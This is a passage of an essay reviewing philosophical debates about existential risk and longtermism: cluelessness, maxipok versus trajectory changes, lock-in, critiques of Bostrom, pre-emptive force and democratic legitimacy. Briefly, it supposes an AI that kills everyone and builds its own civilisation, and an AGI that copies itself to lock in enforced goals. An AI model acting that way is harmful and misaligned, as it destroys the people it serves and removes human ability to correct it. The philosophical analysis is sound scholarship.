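Greaves thinks people can still decide what to do in such a case. There is no more reason to think that stopping will lead to a future dictator than that walking on will, so the two possibilities get equal probability and cancel in the *expected* value, even though the actual effects don't. Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, under which possibilities get equal probability when there is no evidence favouring one over another. The principle can give contradictory probabilities. Someone who knows nothing about the colour of a book could give "red" a probability of one half by dividing the possibilities into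 red and not red, or one in ten by dividing them into ten colours. Greaves replies that the principle is much less troublesome in cases like the old lady's, where swapping the two acts leaves the evidence unchanged.

Greaves thinks other cases are harder. Malaria nets save children, which may make the future population larger or, if parents respond by having fewer children, smaller. A larger population may be good or bad. People have different kinds of reasons on each side and no clear way to weigh them, so they can't simply treat the possibilities as symmetrical. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

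Mogensen suggests that when evidence is this poor, a reasonable person may have a set of probabilities instead of one. Under a rule called maximality, one act is better than another only if it has the higher expected value on *every* probability in the set. Mogensen concludes that, under this rule, a donor who wants to do the most good need not prefer buying malaria nets to paying for treats for sick children.

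Suppose a project would either lower the risk of extinction by one in a million or raise it by the same amount, and the evidence allows any probability from 40% to 70% that it would lower the risk. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, the project's expected value ranges from a loss of 2 billion lives to a gain of 4 billion. Under maximality, funding it is neither better nor worse than doing nothing. Assuming a larger future increases the possible loss and gain in the same proportion, so neither option becomes better than the other.

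One reply is to keep a single best guess and admit that it is shaky. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (2023) treats cluelessness as having probabilities that new evidence could easily change. A donor whose best guess is 55% would expect the project to save a billion lives. At 49%, the donor would expect it to lose 200 million lives, and hardly anyone could defend the first figure against the second. The case for funding research before the project gets stronger as the guess gets shakier.

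*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* instead questions maximality, under which one probability in the set can block a choice that all the others support. A rule could consider how much of the set supports the project. That seems sensible, though someone still has to decide how much support is enough.

Other critics object that, by the same argument, a donor with a wide enough set of probabilities would have no reason to prefer a charity that fights malaria to one that spreads it. Nearly everyone will reject that conclusion, and Mogensen doesn't claim that his challenge is unanswerable. But rejecting it shows only that something is wrong with the argument when it is applied to malaria, and a donor still wouldn't know whether a particular AI project lowers the risk of extinction.

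Cluelessness is no reason to favour ordinary charity over work on extinction, since Mogensen's own example of it is malaria nets. If anything, Greaves and MacAskill's point about lasting states strengthens the case for the asteroid survey, because preventing extinction has an effect that won't fade. The point gives much less support to an act when people can't tell whether it makes extinction more or less likely.

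### What evidence would help

The most useful evidence would come from questions that will be resolved soon and on which worried and unworried people expect different answers. The 22 participants in the project on AI looked for ones that would be resolved by 2030. The speed of AI progress is an obvious candidate, since the panel's median forecast for 2100 rises from 2% to 10% if progress by 2030 is rapid.

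Smaller disasters would also help test forecasts, because people would survive to compare the predictions with what happened. The panel's median expert gives a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Researchers can also study individual steps toward a catastrophe in laboratories, without waiting for a plague. For example, the computer scientist Eric Xing, quoted by Scripps News, doubts that an AI could easily make a working virus, because everything has to come together in the right order and under the right conditions.

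New evidence may not bring people's estimates into agreement quickly. Suppose AI passes a test that it would be five times less likely to pass if the worried group were right. By Bayes' rule, someone who started at 20% should drop to about 5%, and someone who started at 0.12% should drop to about 0.02%. Their estimates still differ by a factor of about 200, but the gap has shrunk from about 20 percentage points to about 5, and the gap matters more than the ratio for deciding how much to spend.

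There is less evidence about how projects affect the risk. Forecasters could estimate the risk with and without a particular policy, such as a pause, much as the panel did for slow and rapid progress. But governments might adopt a pause only after a frightening accident, so the risk could be higher in worlds with a pause even if the pause itself reduced it. To isolate the policy's effect, forecasters would have to estimate the risk in the same world with and without the policy.

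## Whether avoiding catastrophe should be the overriding aim

A government that followed maxipok would choose the policy most likely to avoid an existential catastrophe. Some philosophers who care about the far future as much as Bostrom does think this would sometimes be a mistake, even if the government knew exactly how much each policy would reduce the risk. They argue that people can make the future better or worse without causing or preventing a catastrophe. Other critics distrust the reasoning behind maxipok and fear that people will use it to excuse terrible acts.

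In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, Beckstead (2013) agreed with Bostrom that humanity's long-term potential is extremely important. But he pointed out that many kinds of action might affect it, and that Bostrom's argument gives no special reason to choose the ones that reduce existential risk. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi developed this objection in *Beyond Existential Risk* (January 2026).

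### A safer future that is also worse

MacAskill and Assadi compare each action, *x*, with a baseline, *b*, in which someone simply wastes the time or money. *Px* is the probability that humanity avoids existential catastrophe if someone takes the action, and *Kx* is the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. *Pb* and *Kb* are the same quantities for the baseline. If a future after a catastrophe counts as zero, the action raises expected value by

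(*Px* − *Pb*)*Kb* + *Px*(*Kx* − *Kb*).

They call (*Px* − *Pb*)*Kb* the action's existential impact, because it comes from changing the chance of catastrophe, and *Px*(*Kx* − *Kb*) its trajectory impact, because it comes from making the future better or worse if no catastrophe happens. Maxipok takes only existential impact into account.

In their main example, small terrorist groups could kill everyone with advanced bioweapons, and the world's governments are deciding whether to form a strong world government. This would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero, but it would also reduce moral and cultural diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, making the future 5% worse at every later time. If *Kb* is 1, the existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. Forming the world government would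 therefore cause a net loss of 0.04, yet under maxipok, governments should form it.

The table shows how the result changes with the size of the risk and of the loss.

| Risk of extinction removed | Permanent loss of value | Existential impact | Trajectory impact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | +0.01 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| 1% | 0.5% | +0.01 | −0.005 | +0.005 |
| 5% | 5% | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
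| One in six | 5% | +0.167 | −0.05 | +0.117 |

If a world government could remove the whole one-in-six risk that Ord estimates for this century, it would be well worth a 5% loss. The loss also outweighs the benefit of removing a 1% risk only if it lasts. If authoritarian control faded after a thousand years of a billion-year future, the loss would be only 5 × 10⁻⁸ of the future's value, far less than the gain from removing the 1% risk.

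The example also treats the terrorist threat as a single event. Suppose instead that it carries a 1% risk every century, only a world government can stop it, and nothing else threatens humanity. In Thorstad's simple model, where each century has the same value, without the world government humanity could expect about 99 more centuries, while with it humanity could have 10 million centuries on Earth, each 5% worse. Following maxipok would then be right by a huge margin.

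So the example shows that maxipok can give the wrong answer, though not that a world government would be a bad idea. The answer can be wrong because the rule gives no weight to a loss that isn't drastic. If the world government made the future 95% worse, forming it would itself be an existential catastrophe, and maxipok would rule it out. But the rule ignores a loss of 5%, and perhaps one of 30%, however small the reduction in risk in return.

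### Whether futures fall into two groups

Maxipok would still be a good guide if such intermediate losses were very rare. MacAskill and Assadi call the necessary assumption Dichotomy. It holds that nearly all possible futures are either very good or close to worthless, and that nothing people do can move the future outside those two groups. If so, the only way to improve the future much is to make a very good future more likely.

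The futures within each group would have to be extremely similar in value. On Bostrom's Earth-only estimate, lowering the probability of existential catastrophe by one in 100 million is worth 100 million lives. But if survival is already likely, making every good future better by one part in 100 million is worth nearly as much. Someone who can barely change the odds of catastrophe should therefore follow maxipok only if they have even less influence over how good a surviving civilisation would be.

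Bostrom wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful if likely scenarios "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", and less useful if plausible futures vary continuously from bad to good. He also mentioned the idea that many good-enough civilisations would approach the best possible course over time. MacAskill and Assadi take this to mean that a civilisation able to achieve, say, 1% of the possible value would eventually achieve 90% of it. They compare such a civilisation to an object near a planet, which either escapes or falls all the way in.

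They counter this by imagining an immortal dictator with power over the whole world. The dictator might discover what is morally best and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Evolutionary competition wouldn't force such a ruler towards any particular kind of society. Even without a dictator, people might never work out what is good, or might prefer their own interests.

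An economic argument gives some support to Bostrom's suggestion. As people get more for themselves, their desire for still more fades, but their desire to do good may not. Suppose someone gets ln(*x*) satisfaction from spending *x* on themselves, and 0.001 from each unit they spend on doing good. They will spend their first 1,000 units on themselves and everything after that on doing good. With a million units, they will spend 99.9% on doing good, even though they care about it very little. If future people are enormously rich, a weak wish to do good might be enough.

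MacAskill and Assadi reply that other desires may not fade either. Someone might want to live as long as possible, or to collect star systems as a hobby. And people who do spend their wealth on moral aims may be mistaken about morality and build endless temples to their god. A reader of *Against Maxipok*, a shorter online version of the argument, answers that people who want to do whatever is right, and who share all their evidence, should come to similar views about what that is. This is plausible for people really willing to change their minds. As the reader accepts, it doesn't apply to people committed to one cause, and it doesn't guarantee that the shared view would be correct.

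The other two defences of Dichotomy concern value itself. If there is a fairly low limit on how good any future can be, most futures without a catastrophe might come close to it. MacAskill and Assadi describe a society of a hundred billion happy and free people at any one time, with little suffering and a restored natural world. Few people would give up that society for a gamble with a 99.9% risk of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better. This suggests the best possible future is less than a thousand times as good as the one they describe.

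The trouble is that there seems to be no similar limit on how bad the future can be. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a solar system full of beings who live long lives of excruciating suffering, and a technology that will either end civilisation painlessly before this happens or make the number of victims ten times larger. If ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, people should use the technology only when the chance of the larger hell is below one in ten. (The paper applies the one-in-ten limit to the chance of a painless end, which must be a slip.)

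If there is a limit to how much value happiness can add but no limit to how much misery can subtract, survival can be undesirable. About 10²² star systems are within reach. If a happy society is already near the upper limit, even a 10⁻²² chance that someone fills them all with misery would outweigh the value of a good future, and maxipok would be exactly the wrong advice. A reader of *Against Maxipok* doubts that vast numbers of miserable lives are likely, because people could end lives they found unbearable. However, animals and captive computer minds might be unable to do so.

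The third defence is that the best use of resources might be far better than almost any other likely use. Suppose some arrangement of computers produces pleasure a thousand times more efficiently than anything else people would build. A future that used it everywhere would be so good that almost any other would be nearly worthless by comparison.

There is some evidence that experiences vary this much. In one survey, more than half of people said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. On the other hand, the senses usually respond to the logarithm of a stimulus, so making a light ten times brighter doesn't make it look ten times as bright. Most people would probably prefer ten years as good as the best moments of their lives to a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9% chance of ten neutral years. That suggests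 they don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best they have had, though they may lack the imagination to judge. MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided.

They think Dichotomy fails even if the best use of resources is far better than any other, because different groups might divide those resources. If people with good values control 30% of the stars and use them perfectly, while everyone else wastes theirs, the future achieves about 30% of its possible value. If survival is nearly certain, raising that share to 31% adds about 1% of the possible value. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point adds only 0.3%, because the future it makes more likely has only 30% of the possible value. The further humanity is likely to fall short of the best future, the more useful it is to improve the future rather than only make survival more likely.

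One reader replies that dividing space among a very large number of groups would support Dichotomy, because good and bad territories would average out and all futures without a catastrophe would be worth roughly the same. Averaging makes the total value predictable, but early decisions about who may settle space could still raise it by increasing the average share held by better groups.

MacAskill and Assadi add that people should be unsure about all of this, which makes Dichotomy harder to defend. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that futures fall into two groups and a 50% chance that they are evenly spread should expect many intermediate futures. They could ignore these if much more value were at stake whenever Dichotomy is true. But someone who reasons that way about a use of resources a thousand times better than the rest should also consider one 100,000 times better, then ten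 million times better. If each possibility is only ten times less likely than the one before, the expected value grows without limit, which is the problem of fanaticism again.

### Maxipok as a shortcut

MacAskill and Assadi restate maxipok as a stricter claim about the decisions that matter most for the far future. In their version, any action that is nearly the best overall must also be nearly the best at preventing existential catastrophe. For example, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible overall impact might have to achieve 88% of the greatest possible impact from preventing existential catastrophe.

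In the discussion of *Against Maxipok*, Cotton-Barratt, who wrote the paper on existential hope with Ord, objects to this change. He says a rule of thumb can't be true or false and should be judged by how often it leads to good decisions compared with other rules people might use. MacAskill and Assadi show that there may be better options than those maxipok recommends, but Cotton-Barratt says they don't show that people who looked for those options would do better on average.

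Cotton-Barratt also thinks maxipok can work with the weaker assumption that most things people could lock in that lead away from the best futures would leave the future less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. Locking them in would then be an existential catastrophe, so following maxipok would mean trying to prevent it. He accepts that there are exceptions, such as a universe divided equally between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

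This is a good defence of maxipok as a shortcut, though the weaker assumption is still a guess. It doesn't support the stronger idea that anyone who cares about the far future should work only on existential risk, a view Cotton-Barratt has also argued against. He is also right that the alternatives need better evidence. Estimating *Px* − *Pb* for a project is already hard, and *Kx* − *Kb* is usually harder, because it requires judging what makes a civilisation good as well as predicting how the project would change it.

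### What this century could make permanent

Another possible reason to follow maxipok is that the effects of everything except a catastrophe eventually fade. Dictatorships fall and values change, so a reform made today may not matter in a million years. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this would support a narrower rule, which is to maximise the chance that some civilisation descended from humanity survives. An AI that killed everyone and built its own civilisation would satisfy that rule. So people who think only extinction has lasting effects would have to give up much of the usual case for work on AI safety, or base it on protecting people now alive.

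They also doubt that all other effects fade over time. They think "lock-in", in which civilisation enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave, is at least as likely this century as extinction. It could happen, for example, through artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. A government could order such a system to enforce a constitution. The system could copy itself exactly, store the copies in many places and compare itself with the originals to check that its goals hadn't changed, which no human institution has been able to do.

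Lock-in could also come from settling space. Star systems are so far apart that a group might be able to defend its system against a much richer attacker, for instance by surrounding it with dust clouds or threatening to destroy whatever the attacker wants. Whoever reached a star first might then keep it for as long as the star lasted. In that case, the rules for dividing up space would affect the future long after everyone who wrote them had died.

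Earlier and less permanent events could matter because they might lead to lock-in. A dictator who seizes power for ten years might use them to secure another twenty, and might get advanced AI before the thirty years are up. The dictatorship would look temporary when it began, but most of its effect would come from the lock-in it made possible.

MacAskill and Assadi suggest delaying irreversible decisions, for example with a temporary ban on claiming resources in space or treaties that expire unless countries renew them. They would also keep any one country or company from controlling the most powerful AI, and encourage moral debate before anything becomes permanent. They want people to broaden their focus from existential risk to any event where decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%.

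A reader of *Against Maxipok* argues that AI may not be able to lock in its values permanently. A system that keeps learning may understand its concepts differently over time, and rules that use words such as "freedom" or "harm" would then change in practice without anyone rewriting them. Comparing the system with an old copy would help only if the old copy could apply those rules to new situations. This is a fair doubt about lock-in that lasts for billions of years, but it also applies to a permanent AI dictatorship, which Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe. Someone who relies on it therefore can't keep all of maxipok either.

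The argument for lock-in has the same weakness as the time of perils hypothesis, since both depend on something lasting far longer than any institution has. MacAskill and Assadi give reasons to think lock-in is possible, but they offer no calculation to support their view that it is at least as likely as extinction. If lock-in has only a 1% chance of happening this century, a reform that would make a locked-in future 5% better raises the expected value of the future by about 0.05%. That is half the increase they require for an event to be a priority, but thousands of times more than the increase from a 10⁻⁸ cut in existential risk.

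### "Mere ripples"

In 2002 Bostrom listed disasters that people have learned from, including two world wars, the Black Death and AIDS. He wrote that, tragic as they were for the people affected, even the worst were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" and had not significantly changed the total amount of happiness or suffering, or decided the long-term fate of the species. His 2013 paper added a graph of world population on which the world wars and the Holocaust are barely visible.

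The literary scholars Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods call this callous in *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*. They complain that Bostrom's definition leaves out genocide because some part of humanity survives it. They cite the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who points out that Indigenous peoples have already endured much of what others fear from climate change, such as ecosystem collapse and forced relocation. When Bostrom remarks that there are more academic papers on dung beetles than on human extinction, they reply that scholars have written thousands of papers on genocide, which existential risk researchers mostly ignore.

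Leaving genocide out of a category doesn't imply that genocide is unimportant. But Bostrom also uses the category to rank risks, and his estimates make the ranking extreme. His Earth-only estimate is 10¹⁶ lives. If extinction would destroy that many, reducing its probability by 10⁻⁸ would save 100 million lives in expectation, and so would be worth more than preventing all of the roughly 80 million deaths of the Second World War.

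The critics' discomfort is therefore with the argument itself, and kinder wording wouldn't remove it. Someone who finds the comparison unacceptable has to reject one of the argument's premises, such as that future lives count fully or that value adds up without limit. On a person-affecting view, the same cut in risk saves about 80 people, so preventing the war is a million times more important. A total utilitarian can answer that the comparison is shocking only because nobody can picture 10¹⁶ people.

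Schuster and Woods also have an argument that doesn't depend on counting lives differently. Drawing on Arendt's account of totalitarianism, they say that people who commit genocide want to remake humanity permanently and destroy some ways of being human. Even when it fails, that aim comes close to Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi's dictator strengthens the point. If regimes can last until technology makes them permanent, the winner of a world war could decide what kind of civilisation spreads through space. Past wars may have been more than ripples, even by Bostrom's standard, because nobody yet knows how far their effects will reach.

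Torres, who had earlier worked on existential risk and proposed a definition of it, attacked longtermism in essays for Aeon and Current Affairs. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* describes the main charges. Torres argues that longtermism goes well beyond caring about future generations, that it treats the loss of an abstract "potential" as a further harm on top of everyone's death, and that its advice is not to worry much about disasters humanity would survive, including most of the damage from climate change.

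The response accuses Torres of quoting selectively. Torres gives Bostrom's line that reducing existential risk should be priority number one, two, three and four, but leaves out that Bostrom was speaking of standard utilitarians. According to the response, Bostrom isn't even a consequentialist, someone who judges acts only by their outcomes. Torres also quotes Bostrom's description of a recoverable disaster as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind", but omits the next line, where Bostrom says that perhaps people should regard both a collapse of civilisation and an existential catastrophe as unimaginably bad.

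These omissions do misrepresent Bostrom, as the response says, but they matter less for judging the argument. If standard utilitarians should make reducing existential risk their first four priorities, we can fairly ask what they would do as a result, whether or not Bostrom is one of them. The response has a better answer about "potential", which it says stands for billions of people who would otherwise laugh, fall in love and listen to music. That makes the loss easier to understand, though it won't persuade anyone who thinks that people who never exist lose nothing.

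Torres's most serious charge is that people could use reasoning in Beckstead's doctoral thesis to support white supremacy. Beckstead wrote that, other things being equal, saving a life in a rich country may do more for future generations than saving one in a poor country. The response says that Beckstead thinks all lives have equal value in themselves, that a donation goes much further in poor countries, and that he gave thousands of dollars to fight global poverty while living on a student's income of about $20,000 a year.

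These facts clear Beckstead of prejudice, but they don't fully resolve the worry about his reasoning. If a life's effects on the far future matter far more than the life itself, whom to save depends mostly on how useful each person is to that future. In practice, the lower cost of saving lives in poor countries may outweigh any difference in usefulness, but a person who thinks everyone has an equal claim to be rescued wouldn't want the answer to depend on costs and side effects. Many critics raise this objection to utilitarianism in general, and the size of the future makes it more pressing.

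### Force against a sovereign state

The 2002 paper also describes a case in which preventing an existential catastrophe might justify attacking another country. A laboratory has built a machine that can assemble almost anything atom by atom. With such machines, tiny robots that copy themselves and destroy all life are much easier to make than a defence against them. Other laboratories will soon catch up, and eventually a hate group or a lone killer will release the robots.

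Bostrom wants countries to limit the technology and monitor its use until there is a reliable defence. If some countries refuse, the others should first try persuasion, and use force only if nothing else works. The usual ban on violating a country's sovereignty is "overridden in this case by the necessity to prevent the destruction of humankind". He would treat a decision to develop the technology without enough regulation as an act of aggression, because it endangers the world more than firing several nuclear missiles at random. Any attack should go no further than necessary, and it may be right to compensate the country's people afterwards.

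Schuster and Woods compare this to the justifications governments give for pre-emptive war. They also worry that several governments or groups might each declare a different emergency and use illegal force to deal with it. A mistake becomes more likely as the number of possible attackers grows. If ten states each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that they must attack, the chance that at least one does so is 65%.

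Bostrom assumes in his example that doing nothing would very probably kill everyone, so his conclusion doesn't depend on tiny probabilities or the value of future people. Someone who counts only the living and thinks war is sometimes justified could agree with him. A government that accepted only his conclusion about this example would rarely go to war over existential risk, because it would hardly ever have such strong evidence.

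The danger is greater if a government applies the arithmetic without those conditions. Suppose a war would kill 50 million people. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the war would have to cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.6 percentage points to save more lives than it took. On the Earth-only estimate, a cut of five in a billion would be enough. No government could tell whether a war had lowered the risk by that much or raised it, so a leader could defend almost any war by claiming that it lowered the risk. Maxipok would permit even more if treated as an absolute rule, since it gives no weight to the 50 million deaths.

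Bostrom meant maxipok only as a rule of thumb alongside other moral aims, and Greaves and MacAskill likewise exclude serious wrongs from the duties that follow from their argument. So a person can want to reduce existential risk without approving of atrocities. But in his 2002 case Bostrom does override a moral rule, and a rule that can be overridden whenever enough is at stake offers little protection if 10¹⁶ lives are always at stake. Anyone who wants real limits should make them depend on how likely and how close the disaster is, as Bostrom's case does, and not just on expected value.

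By 2013 Bostrom himself was warning that people could exploit speculative "risk-mongering" to excuse aggression, oppressive security services and limits on civil liberties, and that this could easily increase existential risk. He still thought that some future dangers might require each state to monitor every significant group or individual on its territory. But he noted that a system able to monitor the whole world's population would create its own risk of permanent tyranny.

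In a footnote he suggests that as people worry more about existential risk, they should worry less about smaller dangers, such as a terrorist attack that kills a few thousand. That could keep total fear and the resulting demand for repression from growing. It would also confirm the critics' impression that the view trivializes survivable disasters.

The warning shows that maxipok doesn't automatically support a police state, since a person who followed the rule carefully would count the danger of permanent tyranny. But maxipok gives no weight to the people a government imprisons or spies on if the repression ends after a few decades. Concern for them has to come from the other moral aims Bostrom mentions.

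### Who decides

Cremer and Kemp worry about a small group deciding which risks everyone else should run, partly on grounds of legitimacy. Measures against existential risk can be extreme, and they affect everyone, including people who don't share the moral views of those who propose them. Cremer and Kemp therefore want the field to include a wider range of people and to make its policy recommendations more democratic.

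Bostrom claimed in 2013 that democratic principles would also favour reducing existential risk, because a majority of the world's people would plausibly support it after informed discussion. The surveys by Coleman and colleagues only partly support this claim, since Americans who had to rank extinction against other issues put most of those issues ahead of extinction. Even strong support for the goal wouldn't show which measures people would accept. Someone might pay for vaccines against engineered diseases but reject constant surveillance or a pre-emptive war.

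Democratic decisions have their own problem, because future people can't vote. A majority of those now alive could choose to run a large risk for a small benefit to themselves, and a fair procedure among the living wouldn't make that choice fair to people born later. Cremer and Kemp object to letting people who accept Bostrom's claim about what is at stake act on it without anyone else's consent. Their objection doesn't refute the claim, and it would still apply if all of Bostrom's figures were correct. It applies less to the recent work that Beard and Torres describe, which studies how global systems fail and is less concerned with ethics.

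The same objection applies to MacAskill and Assadi's alternative. A reader of *Against Maxipok* points out that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent. People who tried to improve the future by making some of these permanent might be tempted to act alone. MacAskill and Assadi's proposals to delay irreversible decisions and spread power more widely avoid some of this difficulty, because countries can support them without agreeing on the best future.

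Consent is hardest to get in an emergency like the one Bostrom described in 2002, when there may be no time for a vote. He wanted the public to discuss pre-emptive force well in advance, so that democracies could act before anyone had seen the danger demonstrated. They could use the same discussion to set limits, such as what evidence a government needs, who else has to check it, and when the emergency powers end.
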